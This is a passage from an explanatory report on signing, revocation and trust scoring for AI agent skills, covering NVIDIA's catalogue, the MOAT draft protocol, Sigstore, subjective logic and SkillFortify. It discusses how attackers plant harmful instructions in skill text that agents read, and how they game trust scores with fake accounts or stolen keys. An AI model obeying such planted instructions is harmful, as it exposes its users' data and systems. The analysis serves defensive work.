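2. get the current revocation status of the signing certificate and any certificates between it and the trust anchor;
3. compare the revocation date with a trusted timestamp, not with a date that the signer wrote;
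4. refuse the skill, or at least warn the user, if it can't get an answer.

Without the last step, an attacker who can block the connection to the issuer can hide the revocation. If there is no trusted timestamp, the safest course is to reject everything signed with the revoked certificate. The trust anchor is an exception to the second step because no one above it can revoke it. If someone steals its key, every installer has to remove the anchor's certificate from its own software.

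Replacing a key is also a lot of work for users. The TanStack attack affected two employee devices at OpenAI. Two days after the attack, OpenAI said in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it had found no evidence that anyone had altered its software, but it decided to replace its certificates anyway. Mac users had until 12 June to update their OpenAI applications. After that, The Record reports, older versions would get no more updates and might stop working. A month's notice spares users a sudden failure, but anyone who had stolen a key might have been able to use it in the meantime.

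### What NVIDIA's instructions include

NVIDIA's verification instructions don't list revocation information among the things an installer needs, and the command in its release checklist doesn't take any. In the checklist's signing steps, publishers sign the reviewed folder, publish the signature, provide the certificate chain and verify the result. None of these steps covers withdrawing a signature or telling users about a stolen key.

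A certificate can include the address of its issuer's revocation list, so a verification program could in principle find the list on its own. But an installer shouldn't assume that a successful check means NVIDIA still trusts the key. A company that depends on these skills could ask NVIDIA where it would announce a compromise, and whether the verification program would then reject the old signatures.

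Attackers stole a signing key from NVIDIA in 2022, and Zhao and colleagues include the theft among incidents in which attackers used stolen keys to sign malware. The key was for Windows software, and the theft happened four years before NVIDIA opened its skills catalogue.

NVIDIA could respond to a new theft by replacing the root certificate in its repository and signing its skills again. New users would download the new root. But a company that had stored the old root in a protected place, which is otherwise good practice, would continue to accept the thief's signatures until someone replaced that copy. NVIDIA's newly signed skills would also fail verification there, which might be the company's first hint that something had changed.

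The signed manifest has no date, so companies can't use it to distinguish skills NVIDIA signed before its key was stolen from those the thief signed afterwards. NVIDIA could still publish the hashes of the harmful skill folders, or of all the genuine ones. Companies could then block or keep specific skills without rejecting everything signed with the stolen key.

Someone also has to maintain the revocation information for as long as software accepts the certificates. Zhao and colleagues describe issuers that could no longer revoke abused certificates because the certificates they used to sign revocation notices had become invalid. NVIDIA's root certificate is valid until the end of 9999, so the company can't rely on expiry to end that duty.

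### What signing still makes possible

Signing still leaves an attacker with fewer ways to publish as Alder or TanStack. Someone who registers a similar name can't produce provenance from the real project's repository, so a company that requires that provenance will reject the imitation. The TanStack attacker had to combine three weaknesses, and TanStack says no single one would have been enough. By comparison, registering getpaperclipai took only an unused account name.

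The Windows data weakly support this. Only about one in 67 suspicious files in Symantec's records had any signature information. Signatures may have been hard for criminals to get, but Windows also let users run unsigned programs after a warning, which meant many attackers didn't need a signature.

Signing also helps identify what an attacker released. Kim and colleagues could group malware by certificate because each signature identified a particular key. For TanStack, investigators traced all 84 versions to two runs of one workflow. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) lists the first harmful version and the first safe one for each package, such as 1.169.5 and 1.169.9 for react-router. A company with good installation records could therefore tell which machines to examine instead of treating everything from TanStack as dangerous.

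A signed skill's manifest would allow an even more exact recall, down to the individual file. A publisher could list the manifests of the harmful releases, and software could search any machine for those releases, whichever registry they came from. This works only if installers keep the manifest or the hashes.

Recalling a malicious release still takes time. npm wouldn't let TanStack delete most of the harmful versions because other packages depended on them. TanStack had to mark them as unsafe and wait for npm to remove the files, which people could still install for hours. A skill registry could avoid this delay by letting a publisher suspend a release immediately and restoring it later if the request turned out to be false. But anyone who can suspend releases can also block good ones, so the registry needs to confirm the request without relying on the account or key in question.

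A second check before release could prevent some of these attacks. According to traeai's copy of the postmortem, TanStack's arrangement with npm let its release system publish without anyone approving each version. SLSA suggests having an independent party rebuild the software from the same source and compare the results. This is simpler for skills because most are text and scripts that need no building, so a registry could compare the signed folder with the version that reviewers approved in the publisher's repository.

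Comparing the harmful TanStack packages with their source would have exposed an extra file of about 2.3 MB in each one. This check wouldn't catch an attacker who also controls the repository and the reviewers' accounts.

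## MOAT: a proposal for registries that sign what they list

NVIDIA can sign everything in its catalogue because it publishes all of it. A registry of other people's skills can't sign for their authors, but it can sign a list of the files it has admitted. Holden Hewett's Model for Origin Attestation and Trust is a proposed common way to do this. OpenScribbler's *MOAT* sets out the protocol, which was still a draft (version 0.7.1) in late April 2026. It covers skills and other material that agents load, such as rules and MCP server configurations.

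### One skill, from its author to an installer

Suppose Alder keeps invoice-reader in a GitHub repository, and a registry called North lists it. Alder can add a ready-made workflow, which is a script that GitHub runs automatically. Each time Alder uploads a change, the workflow finds the skill, computes one content hash for its whole folder and signs that hash.

North has a workflow too, which runs once a day and whenever someone changes the registry's settings. It goes through every repository on North's list, hashes the skills and checks which ones their publishers have signed. It then writes the results into a manifest and signs it. NVIDIA's manifest lists the files in one skill, while North's lists every skill in the registry. Each entry has the skill's hash, its source, the time of the attestation, a scan status and a risk tier.

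If invoice-reader has the hash *H*, and North lists *k* skills with hashes *H₁* to *Hₖ*, the two signatures are, leaving out the other details,

*s₁* = Sign(Alder's workflow, *H*)

*s₂* = Sign(North's workflow, {*H₁*, …, *Hₖ*})

The installer needs a program that supports MOAT. The program checks North's signature on the manifest, hashes the downloaded folder and compares the result with North's entry. If Alder signed the skill, the program can also check that signature.

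Alder doesn't have to sign anything, or even know that North lists its skill. MOAT has three trust levels:

| Level | Who signed | Meaning for invoice-reader |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-Attested | the registry and the publisher's repository | North listed these files, and a workflow in Alder's repository signed the same ones |
| Signed | the registry alone | North listed these files |
| Unsigned | nobody | the user can still install the skill, with a clear label |

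The middle label, "Signed", is easy to misread. A user who sees it next to Alder's name may well think Alder signed the skill, when only North did. OpenScribbler treats Signed as the standard level and doesn't want users to think less of a skill because it lacks a publisher signature.

When Alder updates the skill, North's next daily run picks up the new hash and signs it in the same way. No one at North has to look at the new files first unless North adds its own review. If a registry using MOAT's standard workflow had accepted the attacker's repository from the July campaign on skills.sh, it would have signed the altered skills within a day.

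### A certificate that lasts minutes

Neither Alder nor North has to look after a private key, because MOAT uses Sigstore's "keyless" signing. There is a key, but it exists only briefly. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* describes the steps for agent cards, which are descriptions that agents publish about themselves. For Alder's skill they would be:

1. GitHub gives the running workflow a token, a signed statement of which repository and workflow it belongs to.
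2. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties a fresh signing key to that workflow. The certificate is valid for minutes.
3. The workflow signs the skill's hash.
4. The signature and certificate go into Rekor, a public log.
5. The workflow discards the private key.

A thief who copies the key an hour later can't use it, because the certificate has expired. The original signature stays valid because the log entry shows that the workflow signed before the certificate expired. Trusted timestamps serve the same purpose for Windows programs.

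Rekor is a transparency log, which means that anyone can read it and its operator can't quietly change old entries. The log hashes its entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. With four entries *e₁* to *e₄* and a hash function *h*, that last hash is

*root* = *h*(*h*(*e₁*, *e₂*), *h*(*e₃*, *e₄*))

Changing any entry changes the root, so someone who saved the root can catch the operator rewriting the log. To prove that *e₃* is in the log, the operator supplies only *e₄* and the hash of the first pair. Even in a log with a billion entries, a proof takes about 30 hashes.

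The log helps Alder if somebody watches it for entries that name Alder's workflow but match none of Alder's releases. Such an entry would mean that someone else had got the workflow to sign. But a log doesn't keep bad entries out. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) makes this point about the log for the Go programming language, which records the modules that attackers publish along with everyone else's.

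### What the certificate identifies

MOAT's signatures are readable because they give the installer the name of a repository instead of an unfamiliar key. PyPI, which has a similar system for Python packages, explains that verifiers should be able to say "Alice signed for foo" instead of quoting a string of digits.

GitHub confirms that the workflow ran in a repository under a certain account. Fulcio confirms that GitHub issued the token, and Rekor records the signature. None of these steps verifies who owns the account. The attacker who registered getpaperclipai could have obtained a valid certificate for that name. Someone who took over an abandoned GitHub name could also sign under it, and an installer's program would detect this only if it compared GitHub's permanent account number as well as the name.

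The certificate doesn't show that the account's owner meant to sign, either. *DiVerify* (2024) points out that a verifier can't distinguish a legitimate signature from one an attacker made with valid credentials on a compromised machine. An attacker who got into a skill publisher's release process, as happened at TanStack, could have MOAT's publisher workflow sign their files.

DiVerify proposes attaching more evidence to each signature, including how the signer logged in and measurements of the signer's machine. An attacker would then have to imitate the publisher's normal working conditions as well as steal the login. The extra evidence wouldn't help against a criminal who signs malware from his own account on his own clean laptop, because nothing about the signing would be unusual.

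The analyst firm RedMonk argues that identity is the property registries can verify, but often not the one users need most. A registry that accepts any GitHub login hasn't even verified identity.

### What the registry's signature adds

McCann notes that if someone signs a package with Sigstore and uploads it to two registries, the signature doesn't show which registry a user got it from.

This matters for companies that use a private registry alongside a public one. In McCann's example, Acme has an internal package called @acme/utils, and an attacker publishes a package with the same name and a higher version number on the public registry. Acme's software may then install the attacker's package because of its higher version number. The researcher Alex Birsan demonstrated this attack, known as dependency confusion, in 2021 against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations.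 Companies can prevent it with the right settings, but they get no warning if the settings are wrong.

Under McCann's proposal, the publisher signs a package and the registry countersigns it on acceptance. Acme stores the fingerprint of its own registry's key and configures its software to accept packages whose names start with @acme only from that registry. The software then rejects the attacker's package, whatever its version number, because Acme's registry never countersigned it. The proposal assumes that attackers can't get into the private registry or steal its key.

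Some package registries already use signatures. McCann credits NuGet and Hex with proving where a package came from, and adds that NuGet's countersignature is optional and that installers don't enforce it by default. The list should also include npm, which puts a registry signature on each published version and whose command-line tool can check the signatures of other registries that follow the same conventions.

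The npm example also shows the limit of such a signature. npm presumably signed TanStack's 84 malicious versions, as it did the good ones, because it accepted them for publication. The signature was evidence that the files came from npm, which hadn't judged whether they were safe.

The value of a registry's signature depends on what the registry rejects. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that two registries each receive the same 1,000 skills, of which 100 are harmful. The open registry admits them all. The curated one admits 450 of the 900 harmless skills and 5 of the 100 harmful ones.

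In the open registry, 10% of the signed skills are harmful, the same share as before signing. In the curated registry, 5 of the 455 signed skills are harmful, or about 1.1%. Every signature in both registries is valid, and the difference comes entirely from the decisions made before signing. The curated registry has also turned away 450 harmless skills.

A registry can also sign a skill that its author hasn't signed. skillfn, a command-line tool, scans a skill and stops if the scan fails. Otherwise its hub signs the skill with the same identity it uses for every publisher. The publisher has to log in and say whether the skill is their own work, but the signature identifies only the hub. Users therefore depend on the hub's scan and on its record of who uploaded what.

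### A stranger with two signatures and a firm with one

Suppose someone who goes by mothlight opens a GitHub account, writes a skill that tidies spreadsheets, and adds MOAT's publisher workflow. An open registry lists the skill the next day. It reaches the top level, Dual-Attested, because the publisher and the registry have both signed it. North's curator, by contrast, has phoned Alder, confirmed that the repository belongs to the firm, and read the current version of invoice-reader. That skill is only Signed, because Alder hasn't added the workflow.

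| What the installer wants to know | mothlight in an open registry | Alder in a curated registry |
|---|---|---|
| MOAT level | Dual-Attested | Signed |
| Are these the files the registry listed? | yes | yes |
| Did the author's repository sign them? | yes | no |
| Who is the author? | unknown | Alder, if the installer trusts North's check |
| Has anyone reviewed this version? | not as far as the installer can tell | yes, if she trusts North |
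| What does the author stand to lose? | an account that is free to replace | customers and a business |

Most people would be right to prefer Alder's skill, although it has the lower level. The levels rank how much cryptographic evidence there is, and a stranger can generate all of it in an afternoon. The details OpenScribbler lists for each entry don't include how the registry checked the publisher or who reviewed the files, so an installer has to find that out from the registry itself. Adding a field for it to the draft would be useful, although the installer would still be taking the registry's word.

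mothlight's signature does have some value, because a user who has been happy with the skill for a year can tell that the next update came from the same repository. A new account has no such history.

Dual-Attested doesn't require two parties, either, since OpenScribbler allows one person to run both workflows from one repository. It argues that the two signatures are independent because each workflow has its own identity. The certificates do show separate identities, but someone who takes over the repository may be able to run both workflows.

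The case for the second signature is stronger when Alder and North are separate. OpenScribbler says Dual-Attested content survives a compromise of the registry's key. If an attacker takes over North and lists an altered invoice-reader, he can't produce a matching signature from Alder's repository, so the skill drops to Signed. The installer's program has to treat that drop as a warning, because if it accepts any Signed skill, as the standard level allows, the altered version gets through.

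### Withdrawing a skill

In MOAT, a registry withdraws a skill by adding it to a list in its signed manifest, with one of four reasons: malicious, compromised, deprecated or policy violation. The installer's program blocks installation if the reason concerns security and only warns the user otherwise. It also compares hashes across registries, so a withdrawal by one registry the user trusts applies to the same files from any other registry.

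Each notice applies to one hash, so North could withdraw the harmful version that Alder's thief signed and leave both of Alder's own versions listed, which no revocation date could do. But someone has to identify each harmful version, and an attacker can get a new hash by changing a single character.

Sharing notices would also have helped in the example of the three registries, where 480 of the 900 harmful installations came from West. If all of West's users had also trusted North, and their programs had blocked the skill when North removed it at 5 p.m., West's count would have fallen to 20 and the total to 440.

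That would require users to give North a lot of power, since it could also block a competitor's harmless skill everywhere. The installer's program should therefore show which registry issued the notice and why.

The notices also have to be recent. Someone who can interfere with the connection could hide a withdrawal by supplying last month's manifest, which North also signed. North signs a new manifest every day, so a program could reasonably refuse one more than a few days old. OpenScribbler's verification tool can also work offline, but an offline check can't detect a withdrawal made after the program last connected.

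Unlike the Agent Skills format, MOAT would give registries a way to warn people who have already installed a skill. But an installed copy would keep working until the user's program checked for notices and someone acted on them.

### How far the draft has got

MOAT appears to have very little adoption, and possibly none. No registry or agent developer seems to have announced support for it, and nobody outside the project seems to have published a review. In late April, OpenScribbler described the specification as complete and the reference implementations as in progress. It offered a hashing script, a verification tool, templates for both workflows and a skill for testing. Until version 1.0.0, any new version may be incompatible with the previous one.

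OpenScribbler is a small GitHub organisation. In early March it had three public repositories, none of them MOAT, and the most popular had five stars. One holds the documentation for a package manager for AI coding tools. That package manager would be a natural first program to support the protocol.

MOAT also depends heavily on GitHub. Its signing identities come from GitHub's workflows, so an author who publishes elsewhere can't easily reach the top level.

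McCann, who works at the company Mashin, proposes a different arrangement for AI packages in general, in which both signatures would be compulsory. The haiku.skills library, described in *Signing and verification*, offers optional Sigstore signing and lets users list the email addresses and workflows they trust. This suits a team whose members know one another, because no registry has to vouch for anyone, but it doesn't help a user decide whether to trust a stranger's skill.

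skillledger, a set of command-line tools, packages a skill, signs it through Sigstore and checks it against the public log at installation. It describes the result as a Level 3 attestation under SLSA's scheme, though a signing command can't guarantee the separation between builds that Level 3 requires.

Two projects have postponed signing. Microsoft's *OpenAPM v0.1*, a specification for a package manager, has the installer check hashes and leaves publisher identity to version 0.2. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) presents SkillFortify, which factors the presence of a signature into a skill's trust score but leaves signing itself to a second version. A signature from mothlight or hightower6eu would raise that score as readily as one from Alder, unless the score also accounts for who signed.

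There is also some disagreement about whether a short list of approved publishers would do instead. MolTrust criticises Hermes Agent, an AI agent that trusts four organisations by name and treats everyone else as "community", because an author with a year of good skills has the same standing there as an account created five minutes ago. MolTrust has a commercial interest, since it proposes its own verifier. Its complaint is still fair as far as honest newcomers are concerned, but the list has one advantage over a signature check, which anyone can pass, because somebody chose those four organisations.

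*The Skill Ceiling* explains why authors can't solve the problem alone. It tests the design of protections that an author can put inside a skill, such as a list of hashes and instructions for the agent to resist tampering. These protections work only if the model follows them, and an attacker's text reaches the model in the same form as the author's. The paper therefore calls for signed manifests that the platform checks.

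None of these proposals is part of the Agent Skills standard. People made proposals in a GitHub discussion thread while Anthropic ran the standard, according to GW OSPO's *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class*. Since October 2026, the decision on whether to adopt proposals has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation.

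## Calculating trust along a chain of recommendations

MOAT's signatures show which registry listed a skill, but not how much someone should trust the listing if they know the registry only through a colleague. Audun Jøsang's subjective logic, which predates agent skills, calculates this by weakening an opinion each time it passes through another person. SkillFortify, which counts a signature towards a skill's trust score, also lowers the score if the skill depends on doubtful ones. Both methods assume that trust can pass from one party to the next, but computer scientists have disputed that it does so automatically.

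### Why trusting Bob doesn't mean trusting Carol

If Alice is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carol, then Alice is taller than Carol. Mathematicians call such a relation transitive. Christianson and Harbison (1997) argued in *Why isn't trust transitive?* that trust does not work this way. If it did, Bob could add people to the list of those Alice trusts without her consent or even her knowledge, and she couldn't limit her risks.

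*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) gives the example of a garage where Carol services Bob's car. Bob honestly recommends her to Alice because the service is excellent. But Carol serves him so well only because she would like to go out with him. His experience is therefore evidence only of how she treats him, and Alice gets a worse deal.

Christianson also examines an attempted proof that trust is transitive. Alice trusts Bob about a statement *X* if she would believe *X* on learning that Bob says *X*, and Bob trusts Carol in the same sense. Carol now tells Alice *X*, and Alice reasons as follows:

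1. If Bob knew what Carol said, he would believe *X*, because he trusts Carol.
2. Alice trusts Bob's judgement, so she should believe what he would believe.
3. Therefore Alice should believe *X*.

The first step fails because Alice knows only what Carol said to her. Carol might have told Bob something else, or the same words might mean something else to him. In Christianson's counterexample, Carol keeps a spare copy of Bob's secret key and is about to lose power permanently while he is offline. She asks Alice to tell him that his key is a certain string of characters. Bob knows that this message means Carol has destroyed the key. Alice takes it literally and believes something false, although Bob was right to trust Carol and has not betrayed Alice.

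A registry's labels can mislead outsiders in this way. Suppose North marks invoice-reader "approved", meaning approved only for machines without customer data. A colleague who works with North knows this and can act on the label safely, but someone who copies the colleague's list of approved skills without knowing the convention might install invoice-reader on a machine that holds customer data.

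Christianson distinguishes trust from reliance, which does pass along a chain. If West copies North's catalogue, West's users rely on North even if they have never heard of it. They are exposed to North's mistakes, but West's trust in North gives them little reason to trust North themselves unless they know how West chose North.

He also mentions an arrangement in which each party underwrites the next, which would make a form of trust transitive. If North promised to pay for any harm done by the skills it lists, a user would need to judge only whether North could pay. That would work for stolen money, but less well for leaked customer records.

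### A valid key and a reliable introducer

Referral trust, the belief that someone makes good recommendations, has to be separate from functional trust, the belief that a skill does its job safely. In a chain that ends in a skill, only the last link is functional trust. Every earlier link is referral trust. The installer trusts her colleague to judge curators, and the colleague trusts the curator to judge skills. The two have to be separate because a colleague who writes excellent skills may be a poor judge of skills or curators.

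PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), the encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, makes a similar separation. PGP users sign one another's keys instead of depending on a central authority. For each key, the program records whether the key is valid, meaning it belongs to the person named on it. It separately records how far the user relies on that person as an introducer, someone who vouches for other people's keys.

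Suppose Alice has met Bob and confirmed that his key matches the one on her computer. She can mark it valid and exchange encrypted messages with him. If Bob has also signed Carol's key, PGP doesn't accept Carol's key because of his signature until Alice decides that Bob is a reliable introducer. If she knows that he signs any key a friend sends him, his own key is still valid, but his signature gives her no reason to trust Carol's.

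Neither setting covers the kind of functional trust that matters for skills. Alice knows from a valid key that she is dealing with Bob, and from his reliability as an introducer that he checks other people's identities carefully, but she would need further evidence that he writes safe software. Many skill directories show only one account name and one star count as evidence for all three, as skills.sh did for the landing-page skill.

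### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single score for trust can't distinguish a skill that looks harmful from one that nobody has examined. In subjective logic, an opinion therefore has three parts: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, show how to get them from *r* good experiences and *s* bad ones:

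*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

*d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

*u* = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Someone with no experience has the opinion (0, 0, 1), which is complete uncertainty. An installer who has followed 18 of a curator's recommendations without trouble has the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1) of the curator as a recommender.

Suppose the curator's own opinion of invoice-reader is (0.8, 0.05, 0.15). To work out what the installer should think of the skill, she discounts the curator's opinion by her opinion of the curator. If the subscript 1 marks her opinion of the curator and 2 marks the curator's opinion of the skill, the rule is

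*b* = *b₁b₂*

*d* = *b₁d₂*

*u* = *d₁* + *u₁* + *b₁u₂*

Her belief is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, her disbelief is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and her uncertainty is 0 + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.235.

Now suppose she has never dealt with the curator. The 18 good experiences belong to a colleague, and her opinion of his advice about curators is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). She applies the rule again, with her opinion of the colleague in front:

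*b* = 0.7 × 0.72 = 0.504

*d* = 0.7 × 0.045 = 0.0315

*u* = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.235 = 0.4645

Running the formulas for *b*, *d* and *u* backwards converts each opinion into the number of good experiences that would justify it.

| Who holds the opinion of invoice-reader | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Good experiences it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the curator | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 10.7 |
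| the installer, through the curator | 0.72 | 0.045 | 0.235 | 6.1 |
| the installer, through a colleague and the curator | 0.504 | 0.0315 | 0.4645 | 2.2 |

By the end of the longer chain, the curator's careful review gives the installer about as much evidence as using the skill twice herself without a problem. She loses most of the evidence even though she believes both intermediaries more than she doubts them.

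The lost belief turns into uncertainty because the installer doubts her colleague, not the skill. If his advice about curators is worthless, she has learned nothing about invoice-reader, so she has no new reason to think it harmful. In an example from Jøsang and colleagues, a listener mostly distrusts a recommender, with an opinion of him of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). He rates something highly, at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the listener's resulting opinion of it is (0.08, 0.01, 0.91), which is almost complete uncertainty.

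### Other ways to discount

This rule is a choice. Jøsang and colleagues say that trust has no objective transitivity to check it against, and they offer two alternatives. In the first, the listener assumes that a recommender she distrusts says the opposite of what he thinks, so his praise counts as evidence of harm. For the longer chain above, this would raise disbelief from 0.0315 to 0.1035. It suits a recommender who may be working for an attacker, but it would be unfair to one who is merely careless.

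The second alternative uses the base rate *a*, the share of good cases in the population. Suppose a stranger arrives in a town known for its honest citizens and asks the first person he meets to recommend a mechanic. Under the ordinary rule, he should ignore the answer because he knows nothing about this particular citizen. Giving the citizen credit for the town's reputation seems more sensible, but with a base rate of 0.99, the stranger becomes 99% sure of whatever he is told. Jøsang and colleagues warn that this could get worse along a longer chain. An attacker with a new account on an otherwise honest registry would benefit from the registry's reputation in the same way.

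The base rate also matters when someone wants a single probability at the end. The expected chance that a skill is good is

*E* = *b* + *a* × *u*

According to Koi's audit, about 88% of the skills on ClawHub weren't malicious at the start of February 2026. With *a* = 0.88, a skill that nobody has recommended gets 88%. The curator's recommendation raises this to 93%, or to 91% if it comes through the colleague. The two percentages are close, but the second result has twice the uncertainty. Nearly half of that 91% comes from the registry average rather than from anything the colleague or curator knows, so a user who sees only the percentage can't tell how little evidence supports it.

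Later researchers have proposed further rules. In *Subjective logic operators in trust assessment*, Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues set out the properties a discounting rule should have, then designed new rules to satisfy them. The choice of rule affects the resulting number, so a registry that displayed it would also need to explain the calculation.

### When two registries count as one witness

Independent recommendations should reduce uncertainty, and subjective logic combines them by adding up the experiences behind them. Suppose two curators, North and West, recommend invoice-reader to the installer, and each recommendation alone would give her an opinion of (0.72, 0.045, 0.235). If North and West reviewed the skill independently, she can add together the 6.1 good experiences behind each recommendation. Her combined opinion is about (0.816, 0.051, 0.133), with a little over half the uncertainty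 of either recommendation alone.

If West copied North's review, both registries' opinions rest on the same observations. Jøsang and colleagues average such opinions instead of adding them. Averaging identical opinions leaves them unchanged, so the installer's opinion should stay at (0.72, 0.045, 0.235) however many registries repeat the review. Adding ten copies as if they were independent would cut her uncertainty to 0.03 on the basis of one person's single review.

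Jøsang and colleagues call the effect "mass hysteria". In their example, one person passes an opinion of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) to six others, who also pass it on to one another. The last of the six should hold (0.49, 0.07, 0.44), based on the first person's recommendation alone. If he treats each route by which the opinion reached him as independent evidence, he gets (0.76, 0.11, 0.13) and is more confident than the first person, the only one who had any evidence.

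One check can duplicate another without any visible copying. Two registries that separately run the same scanner on the same files will normally get the same result, so the second run adds nothing. Two human reviewers who read only SKILL.md are partly independent, because one may notice a problem that the other misses. But neither will find anything hidden in the supporting files.

Subjective logic also has a formula for partial overlap. If the curators share half their evidence, the installer's combined opinion is about (0.781, 0.049, 0.170), between the two results above. Using the formula requires knowing the size of the overlap, but Jøsang and colleagues concede that dependence is hard to identify. Registries could make overlap easier to identify by publishing who reviewed a skill, which files they read and the hash of the version they saw.

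### SkillFortify's trust score

Subjective logic needs someone to form an opinion of each recommender. SkillFortify instead scores the skills themselves. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* defines four signals, each between 0 and 1:

- provenance (*Tₚ*), which is 0 for an unsigned skill by an anonymous author and 1 for one that a verified organisation has signed and that others can rebuild from source;
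- behaviour (*T_b*), which is 0 if the tool's analysis finds a critical violation and 1 if it finds nothing;
- community (*T_c*), which rises with use, age and favourable reviews;
- history (*T_h*), which is 0 for a skill with past security incidents and 1 for one with a clean record.

The default score is a weighted sum:

*T* = 0.3*Tₚ* + 0.3*T_b* + 0.2*T_c* + 0.2*T_h*

A skill may also depend on other skills, which may have dependencies of their own. SkillFortify takes the lowest score among all of these and multiplies the skill's own score by it:

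*T*(effective) = *T*(skill) × lowest *T* among its dependencies

Suppose invoice-reader uses a skill called table-finder, which uses text-tidy. A stranger uploaded text-tidy this morning without a signature. The signals below are invented, and they treat having no record as having a clean one, so text-tidy gets full marks for history.

| Skill | *Tₚ* | *T_b* | *T_c* | *T_h* | Own score | Effective score |
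|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoice-reader | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 × 0.5 = 0.435 |
| table-finder | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38 |
| text-tidy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The drop for invoice-reader is reasonable, because Alder's reputation doesn't make the stranger's code any safer. The paper describes trust as multiplying along the chain, but its formula multiplies only once, by the score of the weakest dependency. Multiplying all three scores would have given 0.33. Under the paper's formula, a skill with one dependency that scores 0.5 gets the same effective score as a skill with twenty such dependencies, even though each one adds risk.

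SkillFortify then converts the effective score into a level, so a company can, for example, require L2 for every skill it uses in production.

| Level | Effective score | SkillFortify's name for it |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | below 0.25 | unsigned |
| L1 | 0.25 to below 0.50 | signed |
| L2 | 0.50 to below 0.75 | community verified |
| L3 | 0.75 and above | formally verified |

The level names don't match how the scores are calculated. text-tidy is at L2, "community verified", on its first day, before anyone has signed or used it, while Alder's signed skill, invoice-reader, is at L1. A company that required L2 would reject invoice-reader but accept text-tidy, the component that caused the rejection. If a missing record counted as 0 instead of 1, text-tidy would score 0.3 and be placed in L1, "signed", even though nobody has signed it.

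The score also falls over time if nobody updates the skill. At the default rate, it is multiplied by *e*^(−0.01 × days), which halves it about every 69 days. Some reduction is sensible, because unmaintained software accumulates known flaws. But after eight weeks without an update, invoice-reader would drop below 0.25 and be classed as "unsigned", even though its signature would still be intact. A short, finished skill that needs no changes would lose trust at the same rate as an abandoned one.

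### Where the numbers come from

Subjective logic applies exact formulas to inputs that are seldom exact. The installer's 18 good experiences are those in which she noticed nothing wrong, so a skill that secretly copied her passwords would count as good until she found out. Her record with the curator may also come from formatting tools, which are weak evidence of how well the curator judges a skill that handles payments. And a curator who has read a skill once has no clear basis for choosing 0.8 over 0.7, so that number is likely to be a guess.

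SkillFortify tests the analysis behind one of its signals, *T_b*, on 540 computer-generated skills, half of them malicious. The tool caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills and raised no false alarms. But it caught only four of the eight that imitated another skill's name, and none of the eight that exploited a clash with a company's internal package name. An impostor can therefore receive the highest behaviour score. The analysis also doesn't cover how a model will interpret a skill's prose, where many malicious skills put their harmful instructions.

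The other signals are weaker. The current tool calculates trust from local information, namely its own analysis and the metadata the skill declares. Download counts, reviews and a registry's provenance records would have to come from outside. According to the paper, scores should become more informative as registries develop, but that depends on the registries checking what they publish.

No one has shown that the default weights are right, either. The paper recalculates the scores of ten invented skills with 100 random sets of weights. A skill's scores typically varied by about 13% of their average, and the figure ranged from 7% to 17% across skills. The paper also says that skills with mixed signals varied by at least 25%, which contradicts that range. A company most needs a formula for skills with mixed signals, because the choice between a signed, popular and clean skill and one that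 is none of these is already obvious.

The paper proves that the score is monotonic, meaning that raising any signal never lowers the total. It confirms this at 200 points in a simulation, which shows that the program adds up correctly. The paper doesn't test whether the score is useful, which would require comparing scores with later evidence of which skills were harmful.

### What an attacker would do

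Both methods use past behaviour to predict future behaviour, which an attacker can exploit. postmark-mcp had 15 clean releases before the one that copied users' email. Counting each clean release as a good experience gives (0.88, 0, 0.12), so trust in the publisher would have been highest just before the harmful release. Subjective logic has no term for a publisher who behaves well in order to be trusted later. Assessing each new version separately would help, but each would need its own review.

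An attacker can also run many accounts and use them to recommend a skill. Adding up opinions as if they were independent is safe only if they come from different people. In SkillFortify, fake users would raise the community signal, *T_c*. If text-tidy's publisher used them to raise *T_c* from 0 to 1, the skill's score would go from 0.5 to 0.7. If he also signed the skill with a key he had just generated, and the tool gave that signature a provenance value of only 0.2, the score would reach 0.76 and the skill would be "formally verified".

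The paper presents monotonicity as an incentive for honest authors, because signing a skill or fixing a flaw won't lower their score, but the same guarantee applies to attackers. Sometimes an increase in an apparently good signal should lower trust, as with the July skills' sudden rise on skills.sh from a new account. A weighted sum can reflect this only if someone writes the exception into the community signal.

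Updates create a similar problem. When a skill is updated, SkillFortify resets the reduction for age and recalculates the signals. It would have counted the attacker's edit of 11 July as maintenance, and if the analysis had missed the new setup guide, the score could have risen that day even though the skill had become harmful.

A weighted sum also lets high scores in some categories offset a failure in another. An attacker who took over a known publisher's release system could produce a skill with full marks for provenance, community and history. If the analysis found a critical violation, the skill would still score 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7, which is L2. A company that uses the score should block any skill with a critical finding, whatever its total. It should also set limits on what a skill may access, which SkillFortify can enforce separately from the score.

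The discounting rule has the opposite weakness. It multiplies trust values along the chain, so one distrusted recommender turns most of the belief into uncertainty. An attacker therefore gains little by going through someone with a poor reputation, and does better to get a skill past a recommender whom most people rate at 0.9.
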